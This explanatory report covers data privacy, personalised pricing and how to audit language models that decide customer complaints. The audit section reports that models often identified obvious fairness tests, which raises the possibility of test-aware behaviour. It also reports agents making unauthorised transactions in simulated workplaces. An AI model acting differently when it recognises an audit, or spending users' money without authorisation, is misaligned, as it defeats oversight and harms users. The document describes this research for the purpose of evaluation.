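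Hakkarainen describes an Italian case against the delivery company Deliveroo, which ranked all its riders by reliability and participation and offered the best shifts to those at the top. In December 2020 a labour court in Bologna found the ranking discriminatory because Deliveroo didn't consider why a rider had not worked. Trade unions brought the claim, so no rider had to prove which shifts he had lost. People outside a protected group couldn't rely on the same law, but they too could challenge a rule that applied to all of them.

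### The General Motors settlements

The states that pursued General Motors (GM) based their case on a promise the company had made to drivers everywhere. *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims* (Stempel, 2026) reports that GM enrolled millions of people in its Smart Driver programme between 2016 and 2024. GM presented the programme as a way to drive more safely. Oregon's attorney general, quoted in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Nguyen, 2026), said GM had promised not to share the data with insurers without permission.

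According to *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data* (Richards, 2026), the states alleged that GM sold identifiable driving data from every Smart Driver account to the data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis, which used it to build driver ratings for insurers. The states alleged that most people signed up at dealerships, where GM paid staff incentives tied to enrolments, and that staff often accepted the terms without the customer's consent. They also alleged that GM's apps told more than 370,000 drivers they had not signed up, although the company was collecting and selling their data.

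The FTC finalised the federal settlement in January 2026, banning GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. California followed in May with a settlement, subject to court approval, that included $12.75 million in civil penalties. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) sets out its terms, which require GM to delete the driving data it had kept, with some exceptions, and to ask the two brokers to delete theirs. The investigators found that the sales had not raised premiums in California, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data. The state could still penalise GM because its case rested on the company's handling of the data rather than on drivers' losses.

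On October 29, 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. Each state had relied on its own consumer protection law. GM must now get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing driving data, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. It must also tell drivers when their data may affect their insurance rates. Most of these duties last until January 2046.

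The payment is large compared with what GM earned from selling the data. The states say GM sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The settlement comes to about $21 per driver, while GM made a little over $20 million from the sales, or about $2 per driver. Richards reports that the money goes to the states and that drivers cannot claim any of it.

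The published terms of the settlements also do not provide for correcting anyone's premium, although Oregon's attorney general said that some drivers had paid more because of the sales. The settlements bind GM, not the insurers that set the premiums. To correct a driver's premium, someone would have to find out which insurers bought a report on that driver and what each would have charged without it.

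The settlement could even make this harder. GM may email drivers to ask whether it can keep their older data, but it must delete the data of anyone who doesn't reply within 30 days. Deletion protects their privacy but may destroy evidence. A driver who wants to contest an old premium should first ask GM for a copy of her data, which the settlement entitles her to, and request her files from LexisNexis and Verisk.

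Drivers have also sued GM themselves. Their federal lawsuits were still pending in June 2026, and no court had certified a class (Levine, 2026, *GM OnStar Smart Driver Data-Selling Lawsuits*). The drivers can all point to similar promises and data sales. Claims over higher premiums will be harder to combine because GM's customers used different insurers, some of which may never have seen the data.

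### Claims by organisations in Europe

In Europe, an organisation can often challenge a practice without showing how it harmed each person. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for them. Member states may also allow these organisations to act without anyone's instruction, but not to claim compensation.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the CJEU held that a German federation of consumer organisations could sue over how Facebook handled data without naming the people affected. It can be enough to identify a category of people whose rights the practice might breach. An association could therefore act for "customers whom this insurer scored above 8 percent", even though none of them know they belong to that category. Differences between the customers matter little if the association asks the court only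 to stop the practice.

When a joint claim seeks compensation for a breach of the GDPR, each member has to show that the breach harmed them. This requirement comes from *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political preferences, and a man was offended that it linked him to a particular party. The CJEU held that a breach alone doesn't entitle a person to compensation and that he had to show it had harmed him, although the harm didn't have to be serious.

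The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations sue companies that breach certain EU laws, including the GDPR. An organisation that wants a court to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company acted on purpose. For refunds, national law determines how similar the claims must be and whether consumers have to sign up.

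In Germany, for example, consumers must register, and their claims must be essentially similar. The court can set the conditions for payment and the method for calculating it, and an administrator then checks each consumer's claim. That could work for drivers whose bus journeys the app counted, since the administrator could compare each driver's log with proof of the trips. It would not work for drivers who each have a different reason why the prediction doesn't fit them.

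### Combining people's data

An organisation needs evidence about more than one customer, which people can supply by pooling their files. If an app miscounts bus journeys for one customer in ten, a group of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one affected customer, and will include three on average. Trip logs show where people live, work and see a doctor, so members should remove locations that the comparison doesn't need.

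Ride-hailing drivers have taken this approach the furthest. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, helps them request and combine their records. When Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam over such requests, the company argued that seeking data for collective bargaining abused the right of access. The district court rejected that argument in 2021. In April 2023, the Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of account closures was little more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' data to set their pay and allocate work.

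*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips that 258 British Uber drivers made before and after the company changed how it calculated pay and fares. After the change, drivers earned less and waited longer for jobs, Uber kept a larger share of fares, and pay became less predictable and less equal between drivers. A driver with only his own records could not have told whether his earnings had fallen because of a new pay system or a few bad months.

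The drivers were volunteers, so they may not represent all Uber drivers, and other conditions may have changed at the same time. Uber has disputed the findings. The analysis doesn't show that the algorithm underpaid any particular driver, but it does support a joint challenge to the system. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange sent Uber a legal demand to stop using the system and threatened collective proceedings in Amsterdam.

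The Commission's proposed limit on abusive access requests could affect future groups like this, because a company could object that drivers wanted their data to negotiate pay.

### Predictions that depend on other people's data

Pooling gives people better evidence, but they still have to exercise their rights one by one. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier think this approach can't control prediction. In *New paper*, the announcement of a 2024 article on predictive analytics and the GDPR, they call for rules that reflect the collective impact of data use.

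Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier begin by distinguishing between a company training a model on many people's data and applying it to one person. The GDPR clearly covers applying the model, because the result is information about that person, but it may not cover the training if the data are anonymous. Yet once the company has the model, it can make predictions about anyone whose basic data it can obtain, including people who were not in the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this ability "prediction power".

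If enough users of a social network state that they smoke, the company can train a model to estimate from online behaviour whether other users smoke. A user who has kept quiet about smoking then loses her privacy because of what others disclosed. She can delete her own data, but the model will hardly change unless many others do the same, and she can't consent on their behalf. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier compare this to greenhouse gas emissions, where each person's choice slightly harms everyone else.

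They therefore propose "predictive privacy" as a collective good that the law should protect from the moment a company trains a model. This would go further than Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences, because Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object even to some well-founded predictions. They argue that a company acting on a probability is betting on the individual and treating her as if she already had the predicted trait. As a first step, they want companies to publish their predictive models. They would keep individual rights alongside collective protection.

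The argument is convincing about training data. If the hypothetical driver withdrew her records, the model would still estimate her risk at about 9 percent from the other 9,999 customers. The argument is less convincing about the second step, because the insurer can't score her braking without her trips, so refusing the app protects her from that prediction. But as in the example of a voluntary programme, she can pay more for refusing when most safe drivers accept, so her price again depends on other people's choices.

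The main weakness of predictive privacy is its breadth. A doctor who estimates a patient's cancer risk also relies on other people's data, and few patients would want the law to prevent that. Someone has to decide which predictions to allow and for what purposes. Publishing the models would help with that decision but wouldn't get the driver a refund. Several US legislatures have started with a narrower question, whether sellers may use personal data to set prices.

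### Laws against personalised prices

Surveillance pricing is the American term for charging people different prices for the same thing based on their personal data. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment. A ban on surveillance pricing removes the need to prove that a prediction was wrong, that a similar customer paid less or that the seller harmed a protected group.

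On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The bill, Introduction 0891-2026 (EPIC, *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*), covers online and physical shops. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the rule (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The bill exempts genuine, transparent discounts, such as loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans.

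Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, and the bill was awaiting his signature on November 17, Marketplace reported. A New York City bill also becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The Council needs 34 votes to override a veto, and this bill received 44.

The fines are high enough to deter sellers even if the city catches few of them. A shop that overcharges a customer by $2 risks a $1,000 fine, so it loses money on average if the city imposes the full fine for more than one violation in 500. But violations are hard to detect. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, would probably need test shoppers who differ only in their data, or access to the sellers' own systems. For years, the department also did little to enforce the city's hiring law.

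Nobody knows how common personalised pricing is. Smalley reports that suspicion is widespread but public evidence limited, and Saunders thinks that few mainstream retailers do it. A reporter who changed his browser's location found that the same New York hotel rooms cost more for someone in San Francisco than for someone in Phoenix. The Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone battery was low. Waiting for better evidence may not help legislators, because sellers hold most of it. In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

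Smalley reports that Seattle passed a ban in October 2026 and that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have similar laws. New York's state legislature approved one in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. California legislators also considered a ban in 2026, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported (Schwartz, 2026, *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*).

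Other rules allow personalised prices but require sellers to disclose them. EU law requires online sellers to say when they have personalised a price by automated means, and New York State has required a similar notice since November 2025. A shopper who sees the notice knows to compare prices, but she doesn't learn whether hers is higher than other people's or which data raised it.

The FTC issued a draft policy statement on personalised pricing in August 2026. Such statements explain how the agency intends to apply existing law and don't give shoppers a new right to sue. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the think tank Center for American Progress urged the agency in September to go beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving people control over how sellers use it to set prices.

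A general ban on personalised prices doesn't fit insurance easily, because insurers have always used facts about the customer to estimate what she will cost them. A law that banned only demand-based prices could save the hypothetical driver the 180 euros she may be paying extra for staying with her insurer, but it would not affect her risk score.

### Would a ban hurt poorer buyers?

Economists have a serious argument for personalised prices. Suppose a product costs a seller 20 euros to supply. Sixty customers would pay up to 100 euros for it, and 40 poorer customers would pay up to 50. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it does best at 100 euros, where its profit is 60 × 80 = 4,800 euros, compared with 100 × 30 = 3,000 at a price of 50. The 40 poorer customers therefore go without. If the seller can recognise them and charge them 45 euros, it earns another 40 × 25 = 1,000 euros,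 they get the product, and nobody else pays more.

The effect of personalised pricing depends on what the seller would have charged otherwise. If 30 customers were willing to pay 100 euros and 70 were willing to pay 50, the most profitable single price would be 50 euros, and everyone would buy. With personalised prices, the 30 would pay up to 50 euros more each, so the seller would gain up to 1,500 euros, but no new customers would get the product.

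In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) tested personalised pricing on customers of ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website. The company showed randomly chosen prices to businesses that wanted to advertise jobs. Dubé and Misra estimated that more than 60 percent of these customers would be offered a lower price under personalised pricing than under the most profitable single price. The company's profits would rise, but its customers as a whole would be worse off, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained. The customers were businesses, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to poor households.

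Thisse and Vives showed in 1988 that when rival sellers can all personalise their prices, they can undercut each other for individual customers until everyone pays less. But this requires customers to compare offers, and the hypothetical driver may be paying more because her insurer predicts that she won't.

Her case also shows why willingness to pay is a poor measure of wealth. A nurse who needs a car at three in the morning may accept a high price because she has no alternative, while a richer customer has time to shop around. Someone who needs a ride home and whose phone battery is almost empty may do the same as the nurse. A seller that predicts what people will pay may therefore charge a poor person more. Bar-Gill's distinction between preferences and mistakes also matters here, since some customers will pay more only because they are misinformed.

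The New York City bill allows discounts so that poorer buyers can still benefit. Customers can read and check the condition for a student discount, so someone who is refused one can find out why. But a seller could raise its list price from 50 euros to 100 and give selected customers 50 euros off, just as an insurer can present a surcharge as a missing discount. The city would then have to decide whether a discount counts as transparent when only the seller's algorithm determines who gets it.

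## Auditing frontier AI systems for harm to individuals

A company can now use a frontier system to judge its customers, without building its own model, by giving it a customer's file and asking what to do. Suppose the hypothetical driver's insurer keeps its risk score but uses a large language model, a general-purpose program that reads and writes text, to handle complaints about premiums. The driver writes that the app counted a colleague's trips as hers. The model reads her letter, her trip log and the insurer's notes on her earlier complaints, and can either order a recalculation or take no action. It takes no action, so she keeps paying the 360-euro surcharge.

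### What changes when a language model handles the case

An ordinary risk model has a fixed list of features, so an auditor can change one and see how the score changes. When an insurer uses a language model to assess a letter, there is no such list. The letter's length, spelling, politeness and order of events could all affect the answer, although nobody at the insurer decided that they should. The insurer can prompt the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what affected the answer.

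A conventional scoring model normally gives the same record the same score. Language models often generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers about the same letter. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, repeatedly put the same multiple-choice questions to six models and found that the answers varied, including those that matched a stereotype. The conflict ratio measures disagreement between rival models, whereas this variation occurs within a single model.

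Many products also store notes about each user and feed them back into later conversations. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) describes a personalised model as having "a family of behaviors" that keeps changing. An insurer with 10,000 customers could in effect be running 10,000 slightly different systems. An auditor who tests the model with an empty memory tests a version that no existing customer uses.

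The model may also influence a decision that a person makes. If it summarises the driver's complaint for an underwriter and leaves out her work rota, the underwriter can read the summary carefully and still get the case wrong. An auditor should therefore check summaries against the file as well as counting decisions.

### What the developers' own tests compare

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports two tests of bias.

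The first is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers traits such as age, race, gender, disability and social class. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text adds that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100 percent of the ambiguous questions and 89.9 percent of those that contained the answer. The bias score measures whether a model's errors lean towards stereotypes or away from them, with zero meaning no lean. It was 0.03 percent for the ambiguous questions and −0.91 percent for the others.

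This score compares groups, so a value near zero means that the errors don't systematically follow stereotypes. The model still got about one in ten of the clearer questions wrong. The perfect score on ambiguous questions is also less informative than it looks. Boufaied and colleagues found that when models almost always answer "unknown", too few other answers remain for fairness measures to work with.

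The second test compares political viewpoints. Anthropic wants the model to treat opposing positions with equal depth and quality, according to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). In the 2026 card, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3 percent of 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing perspectives. Neither test compares two similar people, or one person's case with a reworded version of it. Anthropic also ran BBQ without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model for its product), so the results may not apply to an insurer's complaints tool.

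According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content, dangerous activities and age-restricted goods when a user is "known or predicted" to be under 18. In OpenAI's tests with these protections switched on, the model followed the rules better than its predecessor in all six categories. The tests are useful for assessing protection for teenagers, but they can't measure how often the system mistakes an adult for a teenager and gives them a more restricted product.

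### The same complaint in different words

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (November 2026), Priest measured group gaps and individual reversals in the same experiment. Priest took real complaints about US financial companies from a public database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three social classes. The main test used 1,000 complaints, which produced 72,000 rewritten versions.

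Three systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a correction without payment, or money. Two were OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy. Priest set Jev's threshold so that it awarded money as often as the OpenAI model in each comparison.

Complaints in an older, college-educated or higher-class style did slightly better. But on the 1,000 test complaints, no gap between groups in the share that received money exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The individual results look much worse:

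| | Versions awarded money | Two versions of a complaint get different decisions on money | Complaints whose 36 versions don't all get the same decision on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

Reversals can be common while group gaps stay small because reversals in opposite directions cancel out, as with the lender's two models. The 3.8 percent reversal rate understates the problem for people with a plausible claim, because most complaints get no money in any style. When GPT-4o-mini awarded money to one version of a complaint, it would have refused another version about 22 percent of the time (half of the 3.8 percent reversal rate, divided by the 8.6 percent award rate). For GPT-5-mini the figure is about 28 percent. All of GPT-4o-mini's reversals came from the 14.6 percent of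 complaints on which its decisions varied between versions. Within that group, two versions of a complaint got different decisions about 26 percent of the time.

The rewriting models may have changed some facts by mistake. Priest had two other language models check a sample, and one flagged a material change in 3.3 percent of the versions, the other in 11.7 percent. Leaving out the suspect versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's reversals in that sample from 5.0 to 4.7 percent. Priest also checked that the systems' decisions depended on the content of the complaints. The difference between adding a documented bank error and making the problem the customer's own mistake moved decisions at least 49 times as much as the largest difference between styles.

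Not all the reversals come from wording. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts a second time, 2.8 percent of its decisions changed, even though its setting for randomness was zero. (That figure covers all three remedies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3.8 percent.)

The study has other limits. The two OpenAI models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and a newer model might be more consistent. The writing styles are a language model's imitations of how groups write, and nobody knows which decisions were correct. Still, the results show that a company can truthfully report group gaps below half a point while a customer's refund depends on how she phrased her letter. These gaps aren't necessarily trivial. The largest, GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 points, means that complaints in the less educated style received money about 5 percent less often.

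Priest also tested an inexpensive remedy, rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social class by 94 and 87 percent, but two of Jev's gaps changed direction, so that younger and less educated styles did better. The rewriting didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's reversals only from 4.1 to 3.6 percent, a change that could be due to chance. A company that fixes its group gaps this way has to measure reversals separately.

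### When the model recognises the test

An audit can also miss bias because of how the auditor asks the question. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 language models to judge requests for charitable aid with names suggesting different races and genders. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 between applicants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the names, and $121 if Lukk also varied the stories to disguise the comparison.

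In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this pattern extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles in each field, gave each profile 40 different names, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

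That is good news about these models, within limits. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to find out what their method could detect. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as 0.067 positions, the largest Lukk had reported, for hiring but not for lending or triage. Names were the only signal of race and gender, so a model might still react to dialect or to a photograph.

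The models usually identified obvious tests. When all four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked the applicants equally every time. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time, and they always chose that answer when it was on a list. When the comparison was disguised, they gave that answer to the open-ended question only 2 percent of the time.

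The experiment doesn't show that the models hide their prejudices when they notice a test, because they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties. A tie between otherwise identical applications is a reasonable answer, whatever the model would do with real ones. A clean result from an obvious side-by-side test is therefore weak evidence of either fairness or hidden prejudice. Someone who receives such an audit should ask whether the auditor disguised the comparison and whether the method could detect a difference in treatment that the auditor had deliberately introduced.

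Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a position, an effect about as large as any demographic difference. The researchers balanced the order across groups, so the effect cancels out of their comparison between races, as it should in a group audit. But a real applicant usually appears in the list once, and if she is listed last, it doesn't help her that others like her were listed first.

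### Inferred traits and agents that spend money

When asked to label the versions in Priest's experiment, GPT-4o-mini classed 96 percent as young, although half imitated older people, and 92 percent as college-educated, although half imitated people with only a high school education. Its decisions still favoured the college style. The gap was about six times as large where Jev could recognise the imitated level of education as where the style was ambiguous. This is some evidence that a model can respond to signs of a trait without identifying the trait correctly when asked, so an auditor should measure the model's decisions rather than rely on its description of the customer.

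Names can have a similar effect in personalised products. Cha cites a study in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black users and *Little Women* to people with women's names. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but the same kind of inference from a name could affect which insurance offers a customer sees.

Such guesses are more harmful when made by software agents, which act for a user as well as answering questions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8 percent, or 4.3 percent when the model was told when to ask the user for approval. The previous model's rates were 38.0 and 7.4 percent. The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

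A purchase can be authorised and still be bad for the user. Suppose the driver tells an agent to renew her car insurance, and the agent has a stored note that she dislikes paperwork. It accepts the insurer's quote of 1,260 euros without looking further, and she approves the payment. Without the note, it might have compared five offers and found one for 1,080 euros. The purchase would still pass a test for unauthorised transactions. To find the 180-euro loss, an auditor would have to save the offers available that day and run the agent again with and without the note. The auditor should also shuffle the offers, in case the agent favours the first one it reads.

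### Following the interaction and disclosing personalisation

Cha's August 2026 paper argues that auditors should study harm where people use AI systems. Cha writes that many current audits assume that an auditor can specify harm without observing real use, that members of a group experience harm alike, and that harm doesn't change over time. A user might welcome food recommendations based on her culture and later find them reductive. An audit that compares average responses between ethnic groups would miss this.

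Cha argues that if a personalised system relied on users to teach it what they consider harmful, the people worst served by the default settings would have to correct it the most, and disclose the most about themselves to make the corrections work. Cha therefore proposes letting users flag a harmful response during a conversation, explain it if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions that other users have written. Participation should be voluntary, and a flag should both influence later responses and go into a report for the developer.

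User reporting works best for harms that people notice. Cha limits the argument to harms that users can identify and report themselves, but a customer who pays 180 euros too much may be happy with the conversation. A flag button won't help her unless she learns how the system used her data.

To address that problem, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, want companies that deploy these systems to disclose what interaction history they keep and how they use it. The companies would tell the public what type of personalisation they use and let each user see the specifics for her own account. For example, the insurer might publish that its complaints tool reads notes from the past three years, and then show the driver the two notes it holds about her late payments.

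Raman and colleagues also want developers to disclose which companies use their models, because a person could be misjudged in the same way by a bank, an employer and a landlord without knowing that all three rely on one model. They recommend testing both before and after release, and note that incident reports miss people who don't realise a system has affected them. Disclosure would give the driver something specific to test, though it wouldn't by itself get her a recalculation.

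### An audit of one person's case

The insurer, a regulator or an independent expert could audit the driver's complaint in six steps:

1. **Save the case.** The insurer records the model version, its instructions, the letter, every document and stored note the model read, the settings and the answer. If the model searched the web or queried a database, the insurer saves the results too.
2. **Repeat it unchanged.** The auditor runs the saved case many times. If the model would give a different answer in 5 percent of runs, 60 runs have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once.
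3. **Reword it.** The auditor has the letter rewritten without changing the facts, and the driver checks each version. At least two people or models should do the rewriting. In Priest's analysis of Jev, the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47 percent of the variation between versions of a complaint, while the effects of the imitated persona that held across both rewriting models accounted for only 1.6 percent.
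4. **Vary the irrelevant history.** The auditor removes or replaces stored notes that have nothing to do with the complaint.
5. **Change something that should matter.** The auditor adds strong evidence to see whether the model responds. If it doesn't, stable answers in the other tests mean little.
6. **Count the reversals.** For steps 2 to 4, the auditor reports how many runs gave a different answer from the one the driver received. She can then replay the case herself.

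The results might look like this:

| Test | Runs | Runs that order a recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Same letter, same history | 60 | 3 |
| 20 rewordings, 5 runs each | 100 | 30 |
| Same letter, without the notes about late payments | 60 | 36 |
| Same letter, with the colleague's work rota | 60 | 58 |

The driver's best argument is that the model's answer depends heavily on the late payments, which have no bearing on who was driving the car. An auditor who only repeated the case would have missed this, because 95 percent of the runs agree with the decision. The fourth test shows that the model also responds to relevant evidence, so the driver should send the insurer the rota as well.

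The result for the rewordings is less precise than a result from 100 independent runs would be. If six versions succeed every time and 14 fail every time, the auditor has observed only 20 wordings, and the true share of successful wordings could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. The auditor should report the results for each version separately.

Like a conflict between rival models, a reversal doesn't show which answer is right, so the insurer should decide in advance how to respond to reversals. For example, it could have a person review the complaint, without seeing the model's answer, whenever more than 10 percent of runs in any of the first three tests reverse the decision. The insurer chooses this threshold, and could reasonably set it lower for a cancelled policy than for a small refund.

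For the replay, the insurer could let the driver remove a stored note or add a document and see the result. This extends the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues proposed to cases without a fixed list of features. It could also tell the driver how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The system should record every run, because a driver who tries 50 wordings and submits only the one that worked has shown very little. The insurer also needs continued access to the old model, because if the supplier has withdrawn it, a replay on the new version tests a different system.

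### Costs and privacy

Computing costs are modest for a short letter. In Priest's study, one rewrite used about 390 tokens of input and 220 of output (a token is a word or part of one), and a decision used roughly the same number. The driver's 280 decisions and 20 rewrites would therefore use about 183,000 tokens, which would cost less than 2 euros at an assumed price of 10 euros per million. If each decision also requires 20,000 tokens of history as input, the decisions use another 5.6 million tokens, or 56 euros. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more. Checking the 20 rewrites at three minutes each takes an hour, and that labour may well be the largest expense.

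An insurer could reserve the full audit for complaints and screen other cases with fewer runs, but light screening misses many disagreements between answers. If 15 percent of possible wordings would get a different answer from the rest, comparing the original letter with one rewording would reveal the disagreement about a quarter of the time, and comparing it with five would do so 62 percent of the time.

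Privacy is harder to deal with, because the insurer has to keep all of the model's input to replay a case, and free text contains details that no feature list would. The driver's letter might mention her colleague's epilepsy or her own divorce. Deleting the file quickly protects her privacy, but it also destroys her evidence, as with the old driving data at General Motors. A reasonable compromise is to keep the file encrypted until the complaint deadline has passed, use it only for reviews and audits, and let the driver download her own copy first. The auditor can run the tests inside the insurer's system and publish only counts. If an outside company's model does the rewording, the driver should know that the company will receive her letter.

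A wider audit would need other customers' histories. Invented histories expose no one, but they may leave out the unusual details that cause reversals. Raman and colleagues recommend using both natural and synthetic data, and keeping information about people's group membership in separate, restricted systems. An auditor could test invented histories first and ask for volunteers only where the invented histories reveal a problem.

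### Mistakes that survive every rewording

An auditor can't fully replay a long exchange with a chatbot. If the chatbot has advised the driver for six months, a different answer in the first month might have changed what she asked later. The auditor can restart the conversation from a saved point but can't know what she would have written next.

The model could also respond differently to tests that don't look like real complaints. Running one letter in separate sessions avoids the most obvious sign of a test in the work by Vohra and Ravikiran, which put near-identical cases side by side. But an instruction that mentions an audit, or a rewording that no customer would write, could still change the response. The auditor should submit the letters through the same channel as real complaints, with the same instructions to the model.

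The most serious gap is that the audit can miss a judgement that is stable but unjustified. Suppose the model takes no action in all 280 runs because it treats night workers as unreliable witnesses about who was driving. The reversal rate is zero, which the insurer could present as proof of consistency. An auditor might find the problem by changing night shifts to day shifts in the letter, but only if someone suspects that shifts matter. A similarity metric also requires someone to decide first which differences should count.

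The model may also give the same wrong answer because the file is missing a relevant fact. If nobody recorded that a colleague drove the car on Tuesdays, rewording the recorded facts will not reveal it.
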